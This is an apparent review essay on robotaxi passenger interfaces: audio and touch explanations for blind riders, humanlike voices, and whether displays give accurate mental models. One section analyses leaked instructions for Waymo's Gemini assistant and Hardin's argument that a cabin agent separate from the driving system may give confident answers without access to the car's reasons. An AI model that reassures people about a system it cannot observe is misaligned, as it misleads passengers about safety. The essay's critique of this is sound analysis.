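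Several participants described their trust in drivers as "blind faith", a habit formed by depending on other people every day. So increasing trust may not be the most important thing an explanation can do for these passengers. Ma and colleagues warn that a single unexplained manoeuvre could damage confidence in driverless cars generally, because there is no individual driver to blame.

These were opinions about imagined systems, and nobody tried a working voice assistant or vibrating seat. Two experiments that Ma and colleagues cite give some support to the doubts about touch. In one, adding touch feedback to a voice interface did not significantly improve performance in a navigation task. In the other, blind passengers who used a device they could feel with their hands reported more mental workload.

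The 2026 experiment by Colley and colleagues tested how much information a car should give aloud. Thirty-five people, 12 of them with visual impairments, followed three online videos of the same six-minute ride. The least detailed version was meant to contain only safety-relevant sounds. The medium version added information about manoeuvres and route updates, such as a detour around roadworks, and the fullest version also described landmarks and the surroundings at the destination.

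Trust averaged 3.10 out of 5 with the least information, 3.97 with the medium amount and 3.94 with the most. The researchers interpret this as saturation, because the extra descriptions brought no further gain. The fullest version contained about a dozen spoken messages, roughly one every half minute, and participants with visual impairments found it less practical than the medium one.

The least informative version was a weak point of comparison because it included little more than sounds for the start and end of the journey. In the article's list of messages, even the sound for a sudden stop is assigned to the medium version. The result therefore shows that people want some explanation, but it is weaker evidence of how much they want. Self-rated understanding also rose, but the questionnaire partly measures how much information people think they received, so a fuller commentary would raise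 the score almost automatically.

People with visual impairments disagreed about which details they wanted. One wanted to switch off the sightseeing information, while a blind participant praised the description of the destination and asked for more, including the car's speed and how far it had travelled. On average, they rated information about unforeseen events 4.42 out of 5 for usefulness and information about sights 3.33. These results support announcing unforeseen events automatically and giving other information only when passengers ask for it or turn it on in the settings.

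A sighted participant became more anxious when the car announced pedestrians, because a late or missing sound could mean that the car had not detected someone. A missing sound is as ambiguous as a missing bounding box, and it is harder to interpret. A passenger has time to compare boxes with the people in the street, but a sound is over in a second.

Blind passengers have fewer ways to catch a wrong explanation. They can't, for example, look for the pedestrian who supposedly made the car brake. But participants in the focus groups recognised familiar routes from the car's movements and sounds, and would probably notice if a voice announced a left turn and the car went right. One participant suggested connecting the car's cameras to Aira, a service in which a person describes what a camera shows. That person could also check the car's explanation independently, which a second channel fed by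 the same software cannot do.

Many people who are legally blind have some useful sight. Colley and colleagues designed a dashboard for them with large icons, strong contrast and no animation, and one of the researchers, who has very limited vision, checked the prototypes. Thin or transparent outlines over a bright, moving street are nearly the opposite of that design, so a windshield display may exclude people who could read an ordinary screen.

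Speech cannot be the only alternative either. As one focus-group participant pointed out, some people are both deaf and blind, and voice control works poorly in a noisy car. For deafblind passengers, learning a few touch patterns is worth the effort, and most blind people's preference for voice is no reason to leave touch out.

### Passengers who are asleep or busy

A sleeping passenger cannot see a windshield display. Sound can reach them only by waking them, which is worthwhile for arrival or a failure that requires them to get out, but not for most explanations, such as why the car has stopped behind a delivery van. Nobody slept in any of these experiments, so which events justify waking a passenger is a matter of judgement.

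Hard braking may wake a sleeping passenger, but by then whatever the car braked for, such as a child or a plastic bag, is behind it, and a display of the present scene shows an empty street. The car would have to store the explanation and offer it afterwards, ideally with a picture of what it had detected. Participants in the focus groups wanted to be able to ask the car what had just happened, and a sighted passenger who has just woken has much the same need. Waymo's current voice assistant could not answer that question because it lacks live driving data.

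Interruptions are more disruptive for busy passengers. Passengers wearing headphones may not hear the car's speakers at all. A phone message could still reach them, and they could read or ignore it, but it would need to be brief enough not to become another distraction.

The case for a second channel is strongest for these passengers, but the experiments provide the least evidence about them. Hamid and colleagues studied people who were using their phones, but the virtual car had no windshield display to combine with the voice. In a fairly simple direct test, all the passengers would read while a display explained the ride, and half would also hear a short tone before each important message. Afterwards, the researchers would ask everyone what the car had braked for, and ask those who heard the tone how often it had annoyed them and whether they would have turned it off.

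## Speaking as a reputable driver

The remaining principle of Morra and colleagues is that the interface should present the vehicle as a skilled, reputable driver, in a pleasant and effective style. People judge human drivers partly by their manner. A taxi passenger relaxes when the driver speaks calmly and knows that a bridge is closed, and gets nervous when the driver swears at the satnav, although neither is much evidence of how quickly the driver would brake for a child.

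The principle can refer to four different things, which are easy to confuse because all of them can raise trust:

| | Example in a robotaxi | Could a car that drives badly do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Being competent | The car almost never misjudges a cyclist | No |
| Showing competence | The car slows early for a cyclist who is about to swing out | Sometimes, but not reliably |
| Claiming competence | A voice announces that the car is safer than a human driver | Yes |
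| Seeming human | The car has a name, a warm voice or a face | Yes |

Passengers can learn how well a car drives only from signs that are more common in good cars than in bad ones, so they can't learn it from a recorded voice that sounds the same in both.

### How trust in an expert breaks

In a 2015 review of research on trust in automation, Hoff and Bashir found that people trust a system more readily when someone portrays it as an expert, but that this trust falls faster after an obvious error. Ekman and Johansson reported both findings in their thesis the same year. When Ekman summarised the factor in 2020, he left out the second finding and wrote only that portraying a system as competent may affect trust, since people may trust automation more than humans who do the same task. Morra and colleagues also leave it out of their design rule, so a designer who follows the rule learns how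 to win a newcomer's trust but not how easily the car can lose it.

Suppose a robotaxi greets its passenger with "Sit back. I can see everything around us, and I never get tired." After ten smooth minutes, it brakes hard on a straight, empty street, then drives on. A passenger who was reading may believe the greeting and assume the car had a reason to brake, so the greeting has helped hide a mistake. But if the passenger was watching the road and saw nothing there, they have seen the car fail at something that looks easy. Ekman, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in what?*, cite research by Madhavan and colleagues as evidence that trust is likely to fall when automation fails at an easy task.

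Some invented numbers show why the fall can be so steep. The watchful passenger believes that the car is either good or poor, and that poor cars brake for nothing 20 times as often as good ones. Without the greeting, the passenger would have thought each equally likely. The greeting raises the passenger's belief that the car is good to 90 percent. After the false braking,

new odds that the car is good = old odds × 1/20

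Without the greeting, the odds go from 1:1 to 1:20, so belief in the car falls from 50 to about 5 percent. With it, the odds go from 9:1 to 9:20, and belief falls from 90 to 31 percent. The drop is larger, but the passenger still trusts the car more than without the greeting. However, the passenger may also realise that a poor car could have played the same greeting. The greeting is then no longer evidence that the car is good, and belief falls from 90 to about 5 percent. The passenger also has less reason to believe any explanation the voice gives next.

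### A name, a voice and a face

In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) tested whether people trust a car more when it seems human. They put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. Another had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and the experimenter explained its features and what was about to happen. The third group had the same automated car, but the researchers called it Iris, presented it as female and gave nearly the same explanation in a recorded human voice. All the participants were drivers, so the results apply to passengers only by analogy.

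People with Iris scored higher on overall trust than people with the nameless automated car (p = .02), although the two groups' answers to the questions about trust did not differ significantly (p = .14). The difference in overall trust came mainly from how people reacted when another vehicle pulled out and hit them, in a crash the researchers had made practically unavoidable. People with Iris reacted more calmly on a combined measure of heart rate and visible startle (p = .001). This may reflect trust, but a pleasant voice could also relax people without changing their opinion of the car. Also, one group had listened to a recording and the other to the experimenter.

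Participants also rated how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate what would happen next and plan a route. Iris scored higher than the other car (p = .002), although both had the same automation. Waytz and colleagues interpret these ratings as a sign that people attributed a humanlike mind to the car. But the ratings also mean that a name and a voice led people to overestimate what Iris could perceive and predict, at least compared with an otherwise identical car, which is worrying for anyone who wants passengers to have accurate mental models.

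Participants blamed Iris less for the crash than they blamed the nameless automated car (p = .03). That was reasonable, because the other driver had caused it, but the experiment did not include a crash that was the automated car's fault. If a friendly voice also reduced blame in that case, it would benefit the manufacturer more than the passenger. Epley says in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2* that a General Motors grant funded the research, and that the carmakers' major challenge was getting people to use such cars. Someone trying to solve that problem would count any increase in trust as a success.

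*AVID* (Aremyr and Jönsson, 2017), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, found no clear benefit in a real car. Participants sat on the left of a right-hand-drive Volvo, next to a blind that hid the human driver, so they were in effect level 4 passengers. On a closed course, the car steered around a traffic cone and stopped for a pedestrian. Each participant tried three interfaces that gave the same information: text with a tone, a cartoon face called Kim with a computer-generated voice, and a video of a man called Isak speaking.

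Trust averaged 5.12 out of 7 with the text, 4.66 with Kim and 5.06 with Isak, and none of the differences was significant. Only ten people answered all the questions, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The text scored slightly higher than the cartoon for humanlikeness.

The participants' comments are more informative. Eight of 11 associated Kim with old technology and felt the car might be lower quality too. Ten felt the faces, especially Isak's, were staring at them. Six said their trust depended mostly on the car itself and the information the interface gave, rather than on the interface's style. A badly done humanlike manner can therefore make a car seem less competent, which gives some support to the advice about a pleasant style.

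A physical character can also distract people. Wang (2024), in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested four voice agents with 24 drivers who sometimes had to take over from the car. The drivers preferred the conversational agents and drove better with them, but the agents with a robot body drew their eyes away from the road.

### Wanting what the passenger wants

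People also expect a good driver to share their priorities, for instance by not speeding to the airport when they would rather avoid feeling sick. Verberne, Ham and Midden (2012), in *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*, asked 61 people to rank comfort, energy efficiency and speed. They then read about three versions of adaptive cruise control, a system that helps a driver accelerate and brake. Some were told that the systems' ranking matched their own, and others that it was the reverse.

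Participants rated systems that shared their goals as more trustworthy (4.40 against 3.95 out of 7). The difference was significant only in a one-sided test; the usual two-sided test would give p ≈ .07. The difference in acceptability ratings was clearer (p < .01). The researchers had found similar effects in an earlier experiment, but safety was one of the goals there, so a system with the reverse priorities might simply have seemed dangerous. They left safety out this time to exclude that explanation.

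Giving drivers information affected trustworthiness scores about as much as shared goals did. A system that told the driver when and how hard it would accelerate and brake scored 4.10, compared with 3.65 for one that accelerated and braked without telling the driver.

These participants judged written claims and never found out whether a system matched them. A robotaxi could let passengers check the claim by offering a choice between a gentle ride and a quick one, both within the same safety limits, and then driving accordingly. If the choice changed only the wording of the greeting, passengers might trust the car more for a while, but without good reason.

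### What the driving itself reveals

In Ekman's test-track experiment, people trusted a defensive driving style more than an aggressive one, which shows how passengers judge skill from movement. The defensive car braked at 0.10 to 0.13 g (10 to 13 percent of gravitational acceleration) and the aggressive one at 0.17 to 0.32 g. At the upper end of each range, stopping from 30 kilometres per hour takes about 27 metres in the defensive car and 11 metres in the aggressive one. If both stop at the same crossing for a pedestrian, the passenger in the defensive car feels the braking begin about two seconds earlier.

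Participants thought the aggressive style resembled a novice's jerky driving. They generally found the defensive style safe and predictable but not very intelligent, and one called it "a bit sluggish and a bit stupid". Yet the same experienced test driver performed both styles, and Ekman and colleagues had designed both to seem competent. Passengers can therefore misjudge a driver's skill from the driving style, although longer distances and earlier braking leave more room for error.

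Trust ratings differed significantly between the driving styles in only three of the seven traffic situations. When the car met an oncoming car, one participant commented, "It just rolls on". Ekman suggests that such situations require so little of the car that people can't tell what it is capable of.

None of these experiments varied both how the car drove and how it presented itself. Aremyr and Jönsson kept the driving the same and found no significant effect of a face or voice, while Ekman changed the driving and found a significant effect. The comparison is rough because the participants and questions differed, but it suggests that how a car drives matters more than how it presents itself. Even so, Kaufman and colleagues found that a wrong explanation lowered confidence in a car whose driving had not changed.

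### When the voice is not the driver

The idea of a reputable driver assumes that the system talking to passengers is also the one driving. Hardin (2026), in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, argues that this is usually not the case and that passengers may not realise it. His position paper proposes research but does not report an experiment. It concerns agents that appear in the cabin as characters and talk with people about the driving and other topics.

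Hardin distinguishes three degrees of connection between the agent and the driving system. The agent may be completely separate, so that it can only watch what the car does and guess why. It is in much the same position as another passenger, except that it speaks with the vehicle's authority. At the next level, the agent receives some explanations from the driving system and builds its answers from them. Hardin says nobody has yet demonstrated this with a humanlike agent. Finally, the agent could be part of the driving model and influence its decisions.

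Many agents appear to be the car even though they are separate from the system that drives it. If a passenger asks one why the car braked, it may give a fluent answer without access to the real reason. It also has no access to the driving system's confidence, so it can sound equally sure on a clear road and in dense fog. Hardin cites reviews that found that humanlike features made people trust a vehicle more and consider it more intelligent, and that drivers relied too much on the automation. The ratings of Iris's ability to perceive its surroundings are consistent with these findings.

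Hardin considers trust too narrow a measure of the possible harm. A passenger who discovers that the friendly voice never had access to the car's reasons for acting may feel betrayed, much as people do when a colleague takes credit for someone else's work. He wants engineers to treat such reactions as hazards and rate their severity, as they do for physical hazards. The comparison is speculative, because nobody has studied how passengers react when they learn about the separation, or whether they notice it by themselves.

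Hardin concludes that using two agents, one for the driving and one for everything else, probably won't solve the problem by itself, citing a 2022 experiment by Torggler and colleagues in which the split made no significant difference to trust. To support that conclusion, participants would also have had to be asked which agent knew what, because people can trust two agents equally and still understand them differently.

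Hardin proposes a study that would do something close to this. Participants would ride with agents that have no, partial or full connection to the driving system, and hidden researchers could simulate all three. During the ride, the researchers would tell some participants how the agent was connected, and would measure trust, perceived risk and feeling of control before and after. The study would be more useful if participants also predicted what the car would do next, which would show whether the agent had given them false ideas about its abilities.

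Connecting the agent more closely to the driving system creates a different danger. If a passenger complains that the car is too cautious, an agent that can influence the driving might make the car cut in front of other traffic. A one-way connection from the driving system to the agent would avoid this, though the agent could still misreport what it received.

### Gemini in a Waymo

Waymo's assistant is a real example of such a separation. According to 9to5Google (2026), Waymo introduced it on 29 July 2026 for the Ojai. It is a version of Gemini, Google's AI model, that passengers activate with an on-screen button. Waymo describes it as "like a helpful passenger" that operates independently of the Waymo Driver, the company's driving system. The assistant can request that the car pull over if a passenger asks, but it cannot otherwise control the car's movement or route, and it has no access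 to real-time driving data. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) also describes the two systems as entirely independent.

Describing the assistant as a passenger is more honest than presenting it as the driver. Gemini also has no face in Waymo's description, so it is less humanlike than the characters Hardin has in mind. But a person who talks to a car and gets a sensible reply may still assume the car is answering, especially if they have never read Waymo's announcement.

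An earlier version of the assistant's instructions required it to keep its identity separate from the Waymo Driver's. Jane Manchun Wong found the instructions in the code of Waymo's app before the assistant's release and published them in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*, which Dataconomy (2025) reported on that December. If a passenger asked how it saw the road, the assistant had to tell them that the Waymo Driver uses sensors, never that "I" do. It also had to admit when information was missing instead of inventing an answer. The released version may follow different rules, since Waymo has changed at least the one that barred the assistant from requesting a stop and made it direct passengers to a button.

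The early instructions did not allow the assistant to explain or comment on what the car was doing or any mistake it seemed to make. This is sensible for a system without driving data, which could only guess. However, the assistant then had to add a general reassurance about safety, so a nervous passenger would hear that the Waymo Driver "sees all around the vehicle" and keeps a safe distance from everything it sees.

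If the car braked for no reason and the passenger asked why, the assistant would decline to explain and add that the car was designed to be safe. It would give the same answer after a near-collision. When a passenger praised the smooth ride, the example answer was "That's wonderful to hear!", followed by a statement that the Waymo Driver is designed for a smooth and safe journey. The assistant was honest about not being the driver, but it vouched for the driver without knowing what had just happened.

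The same instructions mention a better source of information, CarView, which shows a three-dimensional view of what the car perceives on a screen. An assistant that can't explain the braking could at least direct the passenger to it.

### What an honest version would require

The principle is easiest to defend if "reputable" refers to a record. Reputation is useful because it combines the experience of many people. A passenger who takes 100 rides without a serious failure can conclude only that such failures probably happen on fewer than about 3 percent of rides, and a rate close to that would still be appalling. A company with millions of rides can give a much better estimate. Its cars could report how often they crash on similar roads and in similar weather, how that compares with human drivers, and who checked the figures. Saying that safety is the highest priority gives passengers none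 of this information.

A voice that speaks for the car would also need to sound less certain when the driving system is less certain. This requires live information from that system, which Gemini lacks in Waymo's cars. An agent without that information should say so when passengers ask about the driving, in words a first-time rider would understand. "I don't know why the car braked" is a complete and honest answer, and adding reassurance would suggest knowledge the agent doesn't have.

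When a car brakes for nothing, honesty requires telling passengers about the mistake if possible. As the car gets closer, its software may identify the supposed obstacle as a plastic bag, and the voice could then say, "The car braked for a plastic bag that it took for something solid." If the software never detects the error, only people who check the recordings can correct the explanation, perhaps in a message after the ride. Companies have a reason to avoid such messages, which may make passengers trust the car less. But a worse car would need more corrections, so their number could help passengers judge how well it drives better than a confident voice could.

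## Whether the displays give people accurate mental models

A passenger has an accurate mental model of a robotaxi if they have true beliefs about what it can and cannot do, and correctly predict how it will behave. Their model is inaccurate if, for example, they think the car recognises motorcycles when its detector misses them, or expect it to drive around a stopped bus when it always waits behind one.

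To check whether a passenger's mental model is accurate, researchers have to compare the passenger's answers with facts about the car, such as what its detector misses or what it did after the passenger made a prediction. Most experiments on these displays instead asked people how much they trusted the car, how comfortable they felt and whether they had understood it.

### Why ratings do not measure accuracy

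A trust rating measures how willing someone is to rely on the car, whether or not they have good reason to. Comfort depends on gentle braking and a pleasant temperature as well as on understanding the car. People who say they understood why the car braked are reporting a feeling of understanding, which a false explanation can produce as easily as a true one.

Suppose a robotaxi's engineers have tested it thoroughly and know whether each of five statements about it is true. Two passengers, Mira and Tom, ride in it for a week with a windshield display and then judge each statement true or false.

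| Statement about the car | Correct answer | Mira | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| It slows beside parked vans even when nobody is in sight | True | True | True |
| It can detect a cyclist 60 metres ahead at night | True | False | True |
| It understands a police officer's hand signals | False | False | True |
| It can detect a child hidden behind a parked van | False | False | True |
| It drives as well in heavy snow as on a dry road | False | False | True |
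| **Correct answers** | | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| **Trust, out of 7** | | 4.5 | 6.5 |

If the researchers had measured only trust, they would have concluded that the display worked better for Tom. But he knows less about the car than Mira does. He made three mistakes, overestimating the car each time, while she made one, underestimating it.

Tom answered "true" to every question. He would have had a perfect score if the questions had covered only things the car can do, so a fair test also has to cover its limits. Five questions are too few to judge one person, since someone guessing by coin toss would get at least four right 19 percent of the time, but researchers can still use them to compare the averages of two large groups.

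Tests of prediction can mislead in a similar way. If researchers ask a passenger for 100 predictions and the car brakes after only 10 of them, a passenger who always predicts that it will drive on is right 90 times without knowing anything about the car. Researchers should therefore ask at moments when the car could plausibly brake or drive on, such as when a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb. They should also switch the display off first, or the passenger can read the answer from the coloured strip on the road.

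Recent studies of passengers still commonly use ratings. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* reports that a rating called predictability rose from 4.1 to 4.7 out of 5 over three days among people whose display the software kept adjusting. The rating came from four questionnaire items about how understandable the car seemed, and participants didn't have to predict anything. By the third day they had also already seen the same three-minute route twice, so they may have remembered what would happen. The researchers acknowledge that all their measures were subjective.

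Ratings can also change even if the car drives the same way. In a study by Morra and colleagues, passengers thought the car had more control with the full display, although it drove identically with both displays. Colley and colleagues suspected overtrust among the 216 people who watched their online ride.

### What a passenger should know

Passengers can't learn everything about a self-driving car, so designers have to choose what to teach them. In *I Drive — You Trust*, Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues (2019) tried to define a "target mental model" for people in level 4 and 5 cars. They compared experts' and ordinary users' mental models of such a car and selected the parts that seemed most useful.

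The experts divided the system into perception, deliberation and action. Perception includes the sensors, object detection and maps. Deliberation covers predicting what will happen around the car and planning its route and path. Action covers controlling the car and communicating with the people in it. The experts thought that a model of the car's surroundings would be enough for most users to understand its decisions. They considered path planning too complex for ordinary users and believed these users would not want a detailed understanding of the algorithms.

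Sixteen people then took part in a simulator study in which they counted people in a video while the car did two things with no obvious cause. In a forest, it slowed because a deer was standing behind a tree. In a town, it stopped at a green light because it had received data about an emergency vehicle that might cross. After each event, participants saw a picture of the scene with nine kinds of information and removed whatever they didn't need to understand it.

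Detected objects and their predicted movements were most important for understanding what had happened. Participants were least likely to keep the symbols that showed where the information came from, such as the car's own sensors or another vehicle. They also described self-driving cars in general, often mentioning the same parts as the experts in plainer words. Some overestimated the technology, saying, for example, "It is able to foresee dangers."

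Wiegand and colleagues' target mental model leaves out the parts that users considered less important or had misunderstood. According to the article's text, these included maps, the combination of data from several sensors, and the model of the surroundings that the experts had thought sufficient. The researchers kept the sensors, which users often mentioned when describing a self-driving car, although few users had kept the sensor symbols.

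This target covers the car's parts better than its limits. A passenger can know that the car has object detection without knowing that it misses motorcycles. Letting users choose what they need also has a drawback, because people who believe the car foresees dangers have little reason to ask where its information comes from. The source was important in the town, because a passenger who knew the car had stopped because of outside data could work out that it might not get such a warning if the connection failed.

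Participants described both events much better after they had seen the picture (p = .0001). This is unsurprising, because they had been busy with the video and the picture showed them the answer. To test whether participants had acquired the target model, Wiegand and colleagues would have had to ask them about a new situation without a picture.

### A detector that missed motorcycles

The most direct test of what people learn about a system's limits involved drivers who were supervising the system. In *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results*, Yang, Inoue and colleagues (2021) showed drivers the output of a detector that recognised cars, buses and trucks but was designed to miss some other objects, including motorcycles and traffic pylons.

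Eighteen people aged 20 to 25 supervised a simulated level 2 car that drove at up to 60 kilometres per hour. One group had a head-up display on the dashboard that drew boxes around whatever the detector recognised, and the other group did not.

Each participant took two drives. On both, motorcycles and pylons repeatedly appeared in a neighbouring lane, where they posed no danger and were never marked with a box. Near the end of one drive, a car suddenly pulled out in front of the participant's car. Near the end of the other, pylons appeared in the participant's lane. Both times, the participant had to act to avoid a collision.

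Participants rated 18 statements about the system on a five-point scale, once before driving and again after each drive. The table gives the p-values for the difference between the groups on eight of them:

| Statement | Before driving | After one drive | After two drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can recognise motorcycles | .82 | .0029 | .00041 |
| It can recognise bicycles | .22 | .016 | .015 |
| It can recognise objects other than vehicles | .20 | .064 | .045 |
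| It can recognise pedestrians | .36 | .79 | .73 |
| It works safely with motorcycles | .52 | .0029 | .0053 |
| It works safely with bicycles | .30 | .10 | .0073 |
| It works safely with pylons | .36 | .43 | .23 |
| It is reliable | .19 | 1.0 | .41 |

The groups began with similar beliefs, but the people shown boxes learned that the system did not recognise motorcycles. They seem to have extended this to bicycles, which were not among the hazards they met. They were right, because the detector recognised only cars, buses and trucks. It could not recognise pedestrians either, but the groups did not differ in their beliefs about pedestrians. People may have generalised from motorcycles only to the most similar thing they could think of.

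Yang and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. With 18 statements, a strict correction lowers the threshold for significance from .05 to about .0028. Only the result for recognising motorcycles after both drives (p = .00041) passes, and it would also pass a correction for all 54 comparisons. The result after one drive just misses the .0028 threshold. There is therefore good evidence that people learned about motorcycles, but only suggestive evidence that they drew the right conclusion about bicycles.

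The boxes made no significant difference to beliefs about pylons. Yang and colleagues suggest that the group without boxes also learned about such dangers by experiencing them. People can learn well from a near-collision, but one purpose of the display is to let them learn without one.

Six of the statements concerned trust, including whether the system was reliable and whether it was all right to look away from the road. The groups did not differ significantly on any of them, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. Researchers who measured only trust would have missed what the boxes taught people about motorcycles.

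Knowing more did not make people react faster. The groups took about equally long to intervene when the car pulled out (p = .56) and when the pylons appeared (p = .64). Some participants said they were looking at the display at the time, which may have delayed them.

Passengers could learn from boxes in the same way, because they only have to compare the display with the street. But these drivers had been told to watch the road, and a passenger reading a phone would not notice that motorcycles never get a box. Passengers could also draw the wrong conclusion unless the display marks everything the detector recognises, because a missing box might not mean that the detector missed the motorcycle.

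A robotaxi's faults are also likely to be less regular than this detector's. Suppose its software misses one motorcycle in 500. A commuter who notices ten motorcycles a day would see one without a box only once every 50 days, on average, and might not realise what the missing box meant. Passengers can therefore learn of a complete blind spot from the boxes within two drives, but they learn very little about occasional failures.

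### Seeing what the car is about to do

Showing the planned path helps people predict the car's next manoeuvre. In an online experiment, 394 licensed drivers in Australia looked at photographs of traffic as if they were supervising a level 3 car. A strip on the road showed where the car would go, and its colour showed whether the car would accelerate or maintain its speed (green), cruise (yellow) or brake (red). In some photographs the planned manoeuvre was safe, and in others it would have led to a crash. Participants had to decide whether a human should intervene.

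Participants chose correctly 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Trust averaged 5.46 out of 7 when the path was safe and 2.24 when it was not. Participants decided faster when the path was unsafe (4.8 seconds, compared with 6.0 when it was safe) but made more mistakes.

Some photographs also had blue boxes around the road users the car had recognised. The boxes had no significant effect on the number of correct choices (p = .57), decision speed (p = .99) or trust, which averaged 3.87 with boxes and 3.84 without. They were unlikely to help, because the same road users had boxes whether the path was safe or not. The boxes might have had a large effect in a test where the only sign of danger was a pedestrian without one.

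The 87 percent figure shows that people can compare a planned path with a street when they have been taught how. Participants saw an example of each kind of path and had to answer practice questions correctly before continuing. No group judged the photographs without a path, so it is unclear how much the strip improved on guessing from the traffic alone. The percentage is based on 3,151 responses, but 394 people looking at six photographs each could give only 2,364, so it probably includes responses from people the researchers had excluded.

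A passenger who can read the display knows what the car will do in the next few seconds, but may not know what it usually does. Similarly, someone can follow a satnav's directions perfectly for a month and still get lost without it. The test with photographs measured only whether people could read the display, so it can't show whether having used it would help them predict the car's behaviour with the display switched off.

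People can also see a dangerous path and still trust the car. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 experienced drivers in a moving simulator of a level 2 car. An AR head-up display showed boxes, the planned path, both or neither. Six times, the car failed to respond to a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The car gave no alarm, but the box around the hazard was missing or the planned path ran straight into the hazard.

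Drivers rated their trust after each of these failures, with answers ranging from 0 to 91. Those who saw the planned path gave ratings 15.5 points higher than drivers with no display, and those who saw both the path and boxes gave ratings 20.8 points higher. Boxes alone did not significantly raise trust, but they did make drivers feel more aware of the situation.

Showing the planned path therefore raised trust in a car that kept failing, while people who saw an unsafe path in a photograph reported very low trust. The photograph task was different because people only had to judge the path and could take as long as they liked. The drivers saw a path that was correct for most of the drive and dangerous for a few seconds, and their ratings may reflect the longer period. They may also have valued being able to see a failure coming, which would be a reasonable basis for trusting the display but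 not the car.

None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. Wang and colleagues did find an indirect effect. The displays made drivers feel more aware, and drivers who felt more aware took over successfully more often. However, drivers rated their awareness after the event, so those who had just avoided a pedestrian may have concluded that they had been paying attention.

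### Knowing the scene and knowing the system

*Catch My Drift*, by Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll (2018), tested what people in a level 4 or 5 car knew about the situation around them. Thirty-two people sat behind a steering wheel that had no effect and took four rides of about three minutes through a virtual city. They rode with and without an explanatory windshield display, in clear weather and in fog that limited the view to about 50 metres.

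At set points, the researchers paused the ride, blacked out the screens and asked participants questions. Some were about what was in the street, such as how many pedestrians there were, and others were about why the car had just slowed down or what it would do next. After each ride, participants also rated their own awareness.

| Measure | Clear, display off | Clear, display on | Fog, display off | Fog, display on |
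|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 50% | 70% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-rated awareness (1–19) | 10.69 | 13.75 | 8.28 | 13.38 |
| Felt able to predict the car's behaviour (1–7) | 4.03 | 4.97 | 3.25 | 5.06 |
| Trust in the car (1–7) | 4.62 | 5.53 | 4.12 | 5.38 |

Lindemann and colleagues found that the display clearly improved people's knowledge of the situation, especially in fog. Their questions had right and wrong answers, so the results are stronger evidence than the self-rated awareness in most other studies. But the results don't show that people became better at predicting the car. About half of the questions were about what was in the street, and only a quarter were about what would happen next, so they had too few of the latter to score separately.

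The experiment also shows that self-ratings can be a poor substitute for a test. Without the display, people who felt more aware tended to score somewhat higher (a correlation of .38). With the display, overall self-ratings and scores were not significantly correlated, and in clear weather people who thought they had perceived more scored slightly lower. Lindemann and colleagues suggest that the display may lead people to overestimate their awareness, or that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In either case, self-ratings are least informative when the display is on, the condition designers most want to evaluate.

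Average scores can also hide losses. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness*, tested 20 people supervising a simulated level 2 car at junctions. They paused the simulation, removed all the road users and asked participants which areas had contained a pedestrian or a vehicle. Participants answered correctly for 60 percent of the objects marked with boxes and 52 percent of those without. The difference was not significant (p = .14).

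The results for individual objects were more mixed. In light traffic, boxes helped people remember a pedestrian on the far side of the junction (p < .0001) and a car on the far right (p = .02). In dense traffic, people were worse at remembering two cars near the middle of their view when those cars had boxes (p = .02). Gao and colleagues think the cars were already obvious and the boxes gave drivers too much to process. Passengers don't have to prepare to take over, so the boxes may burden them less, but a crowded street could still overload them.

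Passengers could get a perfect score on a test of what was in the street and still be wrong about how the car will behave. Suppose the company updates a robotaxi's software overnight and the car now brakes a second later for pedestrians. The next morning, the display would help its regular passengers say exactly where every pedestrian was, just as it did before, but they would expect the car to brake sooner than it does.

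The two kinds of knowledge are connected, because people can learn how a car behaves by watching how it responds to many scenes. To do this, they have to notice patterns, such as the car always slowing beside parked vans, and apply them somewhere new. Omeiza's quiz tested this with drawings, and explanations of what the car did not do improved people's predictions in new scenes. Researchers could test a windshield display in the same way by having one group ride with it for a week and another without it, then asking both to predict the car's behaviour on unfamiliar streets with the display off.

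### Whether a passenger needs an accurate model

Passengers may not need to know any of this. People can reasonably use lifts without knowing how the brakes work, because engineers and inspectors do. A level 4 car handles its own failures, so a passenger with false beliefs about its detector may arrive just as safely as one with true beliefs. Lindemann and colleagues similarly argue that a merely subjective improvement in awareness can be worthwhile if the car is highly reliable and overreliance is not a serious problem.

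The framework by Kaufman and colleagues, who invented the example of the mother and son riding a robotaxi in the rain, supports part of this argument. In the framework, what riders need to know depends on their goals, and their knowledge can differ from the car's as long as the two complement each other. The mother, who wants to reach the hotel, needs to know less than the son, who wants to learn to drive. But safe travel also depends on knowing when to trust the car and when not to. How much passengers need to know therefore depends on which decisions they still make.

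The most useful fact for people deciding whether to ride is how often the car crashes compared with the alternatives. No display can show this during a ride, and a passenger who knows the crash rate gains little by also knowing how the detector works. Knowing the car's limits matters more for particular trips. A parent sending a child home alone in the snow should know whether the car might stop halfway and wait for help. The booking app could warn the parent before the child gets in, when it is still easy to make other arrangements.

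The case for an accurate model is stronger when a passenger can ask the car to stop. Suppose that in 100,000 rides, 10,000 include a manoeuvre that looks alarming but is normal, and 10 include a real failure that lasts long enough for a passenger to do something about it. If passengers press the button every time they are alarmed, only about one stop in 1,000 is justified. The table compares this with two displays that each prevent 95 percent of the unnecessary stops:

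| | Unnecessary stops | Justified stops | Failures without a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 10,000 | 10 | 0 |
| A display that makes people calmer about everything | 500 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| A display that teaches people what is normal | 500 | 10 | 0 |

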